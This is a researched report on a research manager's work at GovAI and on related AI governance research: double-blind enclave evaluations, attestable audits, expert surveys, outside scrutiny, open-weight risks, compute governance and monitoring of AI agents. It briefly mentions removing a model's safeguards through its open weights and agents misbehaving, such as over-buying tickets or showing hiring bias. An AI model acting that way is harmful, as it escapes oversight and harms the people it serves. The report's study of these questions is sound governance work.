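Google announced the first such test on 27 August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare an AI model that has seen its test questions to a student who has seen the exam in advance. William Isaac, the first author, had given feedback on the 2020 paper. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined traces the pilot back to the framework in that paper and acknowledges that the 2024 test had not achieved the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

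*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lightest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran the first using prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test, on harmful content specific to Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and the enclave was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts or the answers.

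Google also wanted to hide parts of its code, but then AVERI could not rule out that the hidden code would copy AVERI's prompts and send them out. The team's solution was to let a party black out sections while software checks that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. This only partly worked, because Gemini relies on proprietary components that the team considered too hard to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code could not be inspected.

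Google's services also verified the enclave's signature, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud, so AVERI still had to trust the company whose model it was testing, although less than with an ordinary interface. The technical report does not give the number of prompts or the model's scores, and people from the participating organisations wrote it. The report is good evidence that a large company will put a commercial model into such a system, but weaker evidence that the system would withstand a company determined to cheat.

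Model size is another limit. The pilot used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many, and the 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. The enclave's computing overhead is a smaller concern, since the authors put it below 5 per cent. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

### Proving which model is running

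Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of Bluemke's second use in *Attestable Audits* (2025). An enclave runs the audit and publishes the score with a hash of the model. Later, another enclave loads the model for users and shuts down if the hash does not match. Each reply comes with a signed statement that ties it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

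They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests:

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on an ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

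The enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the cost of the enclave. The enclave had no graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that adding one would cut the overhead to about five times.

The gap in accuracy matters more, because the design lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one on the assumption that the two behave alike. In this experiment, their accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points on one test, partly because of the compression, so a user of the full model would hold a certificate for a slightly different model.

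None of these trials covered private monitoring, joint ownership of a model or regulatory markets. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) still listed outside access to models, verifiable audits and shared governance as unsolved. Garfinkel and Trask were among the co-authors. Common standards also look some way off, since the three enclave projects each ran on a different cloud service, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

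### Access still depends on the company

The main objection to this approach is that technology cannot make a company open its models to outsiders. In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the company could reject any question, including one it expected to have an embarrassing answer.

Beers and Toner reply that, with these tools, companies can no longer cite users' privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing. This claim was premature in 2025, when the only trial with secrecy on both sides had used public material. The 2026 pilot makes it more convincing for small models, though Google still could not open all of its code to inspection. Beers and Toner's employer, a research centre at Georgetown University, is among the early funders and supporters that OpenMined thanks.

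The reply works best for companies that want to prove something. Google gains from the pilot because customers and governments have more reason to believe a score when the model could not have seen the questions. A company with something to hide has no such incentive, and would still have its real reason for refusing access if its stated reason were removed. Beers and Toner accept this and call for laws that protect researchers from retaliation and require companies to cooperate with important studies. They cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

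The US government's AI testing centre has agreed to do joint research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. By September 2026, some leading companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure the results are useful. An enclave can prove that a company ran the agreed test on the agreed model, but people still have to decide whether it was a good test.

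## What did Bluemke do at GovAI, and what came next?

Bluemke managed research at GovAI from about early 2022 to early 2024. Most of the job was helping other people do research, and its best-documented result is a fellowship for newcomers to AI governance. Bluemke also co-wrote at least six papers there, five of them with six to 21 other authors.

Bluemke already knew GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, from the 2020 paper on structured transparency. Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Garfinkel's research has covered the security implications of AI, the causes of war and the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology.

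GovAI grew out of a research group at Yale, and Garfinkel was one of that group's first members. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's founding within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2018, though GovAI dates its work from 2016. After GovAI separated from Oxford in 2021, Garfinkel became acting director, replacing the founder, Allan Dafoe, who had gone to DeepMind. GovAI said leaving Oxford gave it more freedom in hiring and designing programmes. It was not yet legally independent, because the charity Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor until 2024.

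Bluemke probably started at GovAI in the first half of 2022, the year the nanobubble paper came out, but public sources do not give the date. When GovAI announced its relaunch as a non-profit, it did not list Bluemke among its core team, and it invited applications for a Summer Fellowship, most likely that of 2022. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Bluemke was in charge of research management for "about two years", and a successor took over part of the work in early 2024.

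### The research manager's job

GovAI's plans to hire its next research manager give the clearest description of the post. The new manager would maintain a lively intellectual environment, help researchers coordinate, handle the practical side of their projects and get the results to people who could use them. GovAI had about 25 staff by May 2024 and had spent $3.9 million in 2023, so this was a senior job in a small organisation.

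Bluemke also ran the Seasonal Fellowship, which brings people to Oxford for three months in winter or summer to work on a research project under a supervisor. GovAI writes that Bluemke turned it from "a four-person cohort with very little structure" into a large, organised programme. Besides supervision, fellows began to receive regular question-and-answer sessions, career advice and a chance to do practical policy work.

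GovAI hosted 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. It planned for 37 in 2024 and later reported 36. These are yearly totals, while the original four were a single cohort, so it is fairer to compare four with the 2023 average of 12 per cohort. Former fellows took jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, the think tanks RAND and AI Now, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

This is an employer's farewell to a departing colleague, and such texts rarely mention what went badly. There is little independent evidence to check it against. The fellowship figures also come from GovAI, whose *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) thanks the supervisors without naming Bluemke.

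The fellowship did grow, but Bluemke's share of the credit is uncertain. Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, and GovAI saw more job openings in the field than ever before. Applications then rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, by which time Bluemke had handed over the fellowship, so outside interest clearly mattered a great deal. But a programme with barely any structure could not have absorbed three times as many people, so someone had to build that structure.

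It is also hard to tell how much the fellowship helped participants. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that it had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50 per cent, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. GovAI had about 28 applications for each fellow it hosted in 2023, and anyone selected already had good prospects.

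### What experts wanted from AI companies

In spring 2023, GovAI asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do about safety. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people and received 51 replies, which they reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Bluemke is sixth of the paper's seven authors, all of whom also took notes and moderated at a workshop for the same experts.

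Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a majority agreed with 49 of them. The most popular practices, each with 98 per cent agreement, included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting third parties audit models.

The average ratings differed by workplace:

| | Everyone | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
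|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.39 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Companies should scrutinise each other | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government body before deployment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff were more favourable overall than either of the other groups, by a statistically significant margin. They seem to have been less keen, though, on telling governments about a release in advance. None of the differences on single statements was significant, because the groups were small, with 25 company staff and 13 people in each of the others.

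The high agreement is less impressive than it looks because the statements were so general. It is easy to support an audit when nobody has said who will do it, what they may see or what happens if the model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this wording raised the scores, but they call it "a feature, not a bug" because broad support shows which practices are worth working out in detail. That is a fair defence of using the survey to choose an agenda, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to require. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew.

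Companies have since had to supply some of the missing detail. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set limits on acceptable risk and explain how the company will stay within them. GovAI gave several companies feedback on their drafts, designed a rubric for grading the frameworks, and held a conference on them with the UK AI Security Institute in November 2024. In 2025 it was setting up a team to study, among other things, where the limits for dangerous capabilities should lie. Nearly everyone had agreed two years earlier to test for such capabilities, but it was still unclear what result should stop a release.

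### Six conditions for outside scrutiny

The survey left open what a good audit would need. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) tried to answer that question for the most capable language models. Bluemke is sixth of the ten authors, one of whom worked at OpenMined. They start from the premise that governments and the public need reliable information about AI, and that developers have reasons to hide problems or avoid finding them. Tobacco companies set a precedent by concealing evidence of their products' harms for about fifty years.

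External scrutiny could correct this, but only if it meets six requirements, whose initials spell ASPIRE:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators can study the model, fine-tune it and see data on its effects |
| Searching attitude | They look for unknown problems as well as running standard tests |
| Proportionality | Riskier models receive more scrutiny |
| Independence | The developer gives up some control over who evaluates, what they examine and who hears the results |
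| Resources | Evaluators have enough time, money and computing power |
| Expertise | They include people from many backgrounds, and specialists where a risk demands them |

Several of these come from failures in other industries. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, so standard tests are not enough. Enron's auditors lacked independence from its managers and missed a huge fraud. A rushed certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Anderljung and colleagues recommend at least six months of outside testing before a frontier model is released, and warn that bad scrutiny may be worse than useless because it creates "a false sense of security".

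They also ask policymakers to support structured access and privacy-enhancing technologies. This recommendation is the closest to Bluemke's earlier work, though the paper has no record of who wrote which passage.

The requirements are difficult to meet together. Developers are supposed to fund the scrutiny at rates that attract leading experts, without controlling how evaluators are chosen or paid. Someone else would have to hold the money and pick the evaluators, and the paper does not specify who. Expertise is also a problem, since only a few government bodies may have knowledge of biological weapons.

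Google's double-blind pilot in 2026 made progress on access but did less for independence, because Google still had to agree to take part. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that whoever grants access holds a "de-facto veto" over scrutiny.

### Open models

Publishing a model's weights would remove that veto, but it would also let anyone misuse the model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Bluemke is listed near the end of the 22 authors, and according to the report, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

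Openness has worked well for ordinary software because publishing code helps defenders find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues expect powerful AI to be different, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards or train it in new harmful skills. Flaws in a model are also hard to fix, and the developer cannot make everyone install a fixed version.

Critics reply that keeping models closed lets a few companies control AI and decide who may check it. Seger and colleagues accept that this is a drawback. They suggest alternatives such as gradual release, special access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of major decisions. Of these, only democratic oversight would take much power away from the companies, and it is the hardest to set up.

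According to GovAI, the report came up in the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and was to form the basis of an OECD report. GovAI's researchers have since paid more attention to what happens when restrictions fail. GovAI highlights work by Jamie Bernardi and others, who argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. They want society to also prepare defences, for example against election interference and cyberterrorism.

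### Computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is an unusually good point for governments to intervene because chips, unlike model weights, are hard to copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, regulators can measure how much computing someone uses, and a few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking.

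Compute governance could therefore help governments see who is building advanced AI, direct resources towards useful projects and enforce rules. For example, cloud companies might have to report large training runs, or an international registry might track chips. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

Bluemke is twelfth of 19 authors and is not among the eight primary authors. Authors are listed roughly in order of contribution, so Bluemke's part was probably modest. The paper recommends privacy-preserving ways of monitoring hardware, but again does not identify who proposed them.

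Technical progress could undermine this approach. Suppose a government requires reports on training runs that use 100 units of computing or more, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once needed 100 units needs 12.5, and its developer no longer has to report it. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more people. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls periodically and leaving small-scale computing alone. These recommendations will conflict if small-scale computing becomes enough to train dangerous models.

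GovAI followed the paper with work on cloud providers and on computing thresholds in regulation. It said it would prioritize companies' safety frameworks, regulation and threat assessment in 2025, and did not list compute governance as a separate area. Lennart Heim, the paper's second author and GovAI's leading specialist on compute governance, had left for RAND. Heim had first come to GovAI as a Winter Fellow with limited experience and is the fellowship's most prominent success.

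### AI agents

Bluemke co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) and is listed seventh of 12 authors. An AI agent pursues a goal with little supervision, for example by planning a holiday and buying the tickets. The paper argues that governing such systems requires information about where, why, how and by whom they are used.

They examine three ways to get this information. An identifier would let an airline know that its customer is an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring might catch the agent buying 400 tickets instead of four in time to stop it. A log of its activity would let an investigator find out later what went wrong. Logs could also reveal problems that develop slowly and aren't visible in any single case, such as a hiring agent's bias against certain applicants.

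The same records could expose people's private lives, because an agent that books holidays may also read email and handle money. Someone running an agent on their own computer could leave out the identifier and the log. Websites could turn away unidentified agents, but whoever issued the identifiers would then have a lot of power. Chan and colleagues call for more research rather than immediate adoption because of the risks to privacy and the concentration of power.

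A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility as limited, because agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Businesses may adopt some of the measures for their own reasons. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a design for companies that deploy agents, includes identity records, task histories and a way to pause or stop an agent. One reason it gives for keeping records is that companies need accurate ones to send invoices. The records would also help a company supervise its agents, but regulators and researchers would see them only if the company shared them or the law required it.

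### The move to Anthropic

In early 2024, Valerie Belu took over the fellowships from Bluemke. GovAI announced that Bluemke's next role would be "building key new programmes at Anthropic". It reported that three core staff left in that period. Two of them, Bluemke and Anne le Roux, went to Anthropic, where le Roux became chief of staff to the company's president in 2023. The acknowledgements of OpenMined's 2024 secure-enclave test also list Bluemke's affiliation as Anthropic.

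GovAI divided up and expanded the work Bluemke had done. Belu became head of talent development in January 2025, and Stephen Clare joined as a research manager to support the longer-term visiting scholars and the core research team. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed Garfinkel as executive director, Belu as director of talent and five research managers. Bluemke was not among the staff or the outside affiliates, who included Heim and Trask.

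Public sources do not describe the programmes at Anthropic or give Bluemke's job title there. They also do not show whether Bluemke was still at the company in 2026.
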